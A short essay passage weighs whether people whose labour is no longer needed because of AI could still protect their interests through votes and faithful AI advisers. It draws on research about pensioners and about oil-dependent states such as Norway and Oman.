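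The main objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to protect their interests. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies they have generous pensions because they vote in large numbers. A faithful AI adviser could also explain a complicated bill or warn its user that a policy would reduce their power. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, so the pensioners' example doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

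Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without relying on most people's labour. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic.

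Both findings allow that the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter. All Norwegians had been able to vote for more than half a century when companies struck oil there in 1969, and their parliament put much of the revenue into a fund for the whole country. Oman had no elected parliament when it began exporting oil in 1967, and it had hardly any modern hospitals or schools until the sultan's son took the throne from him in 1970.
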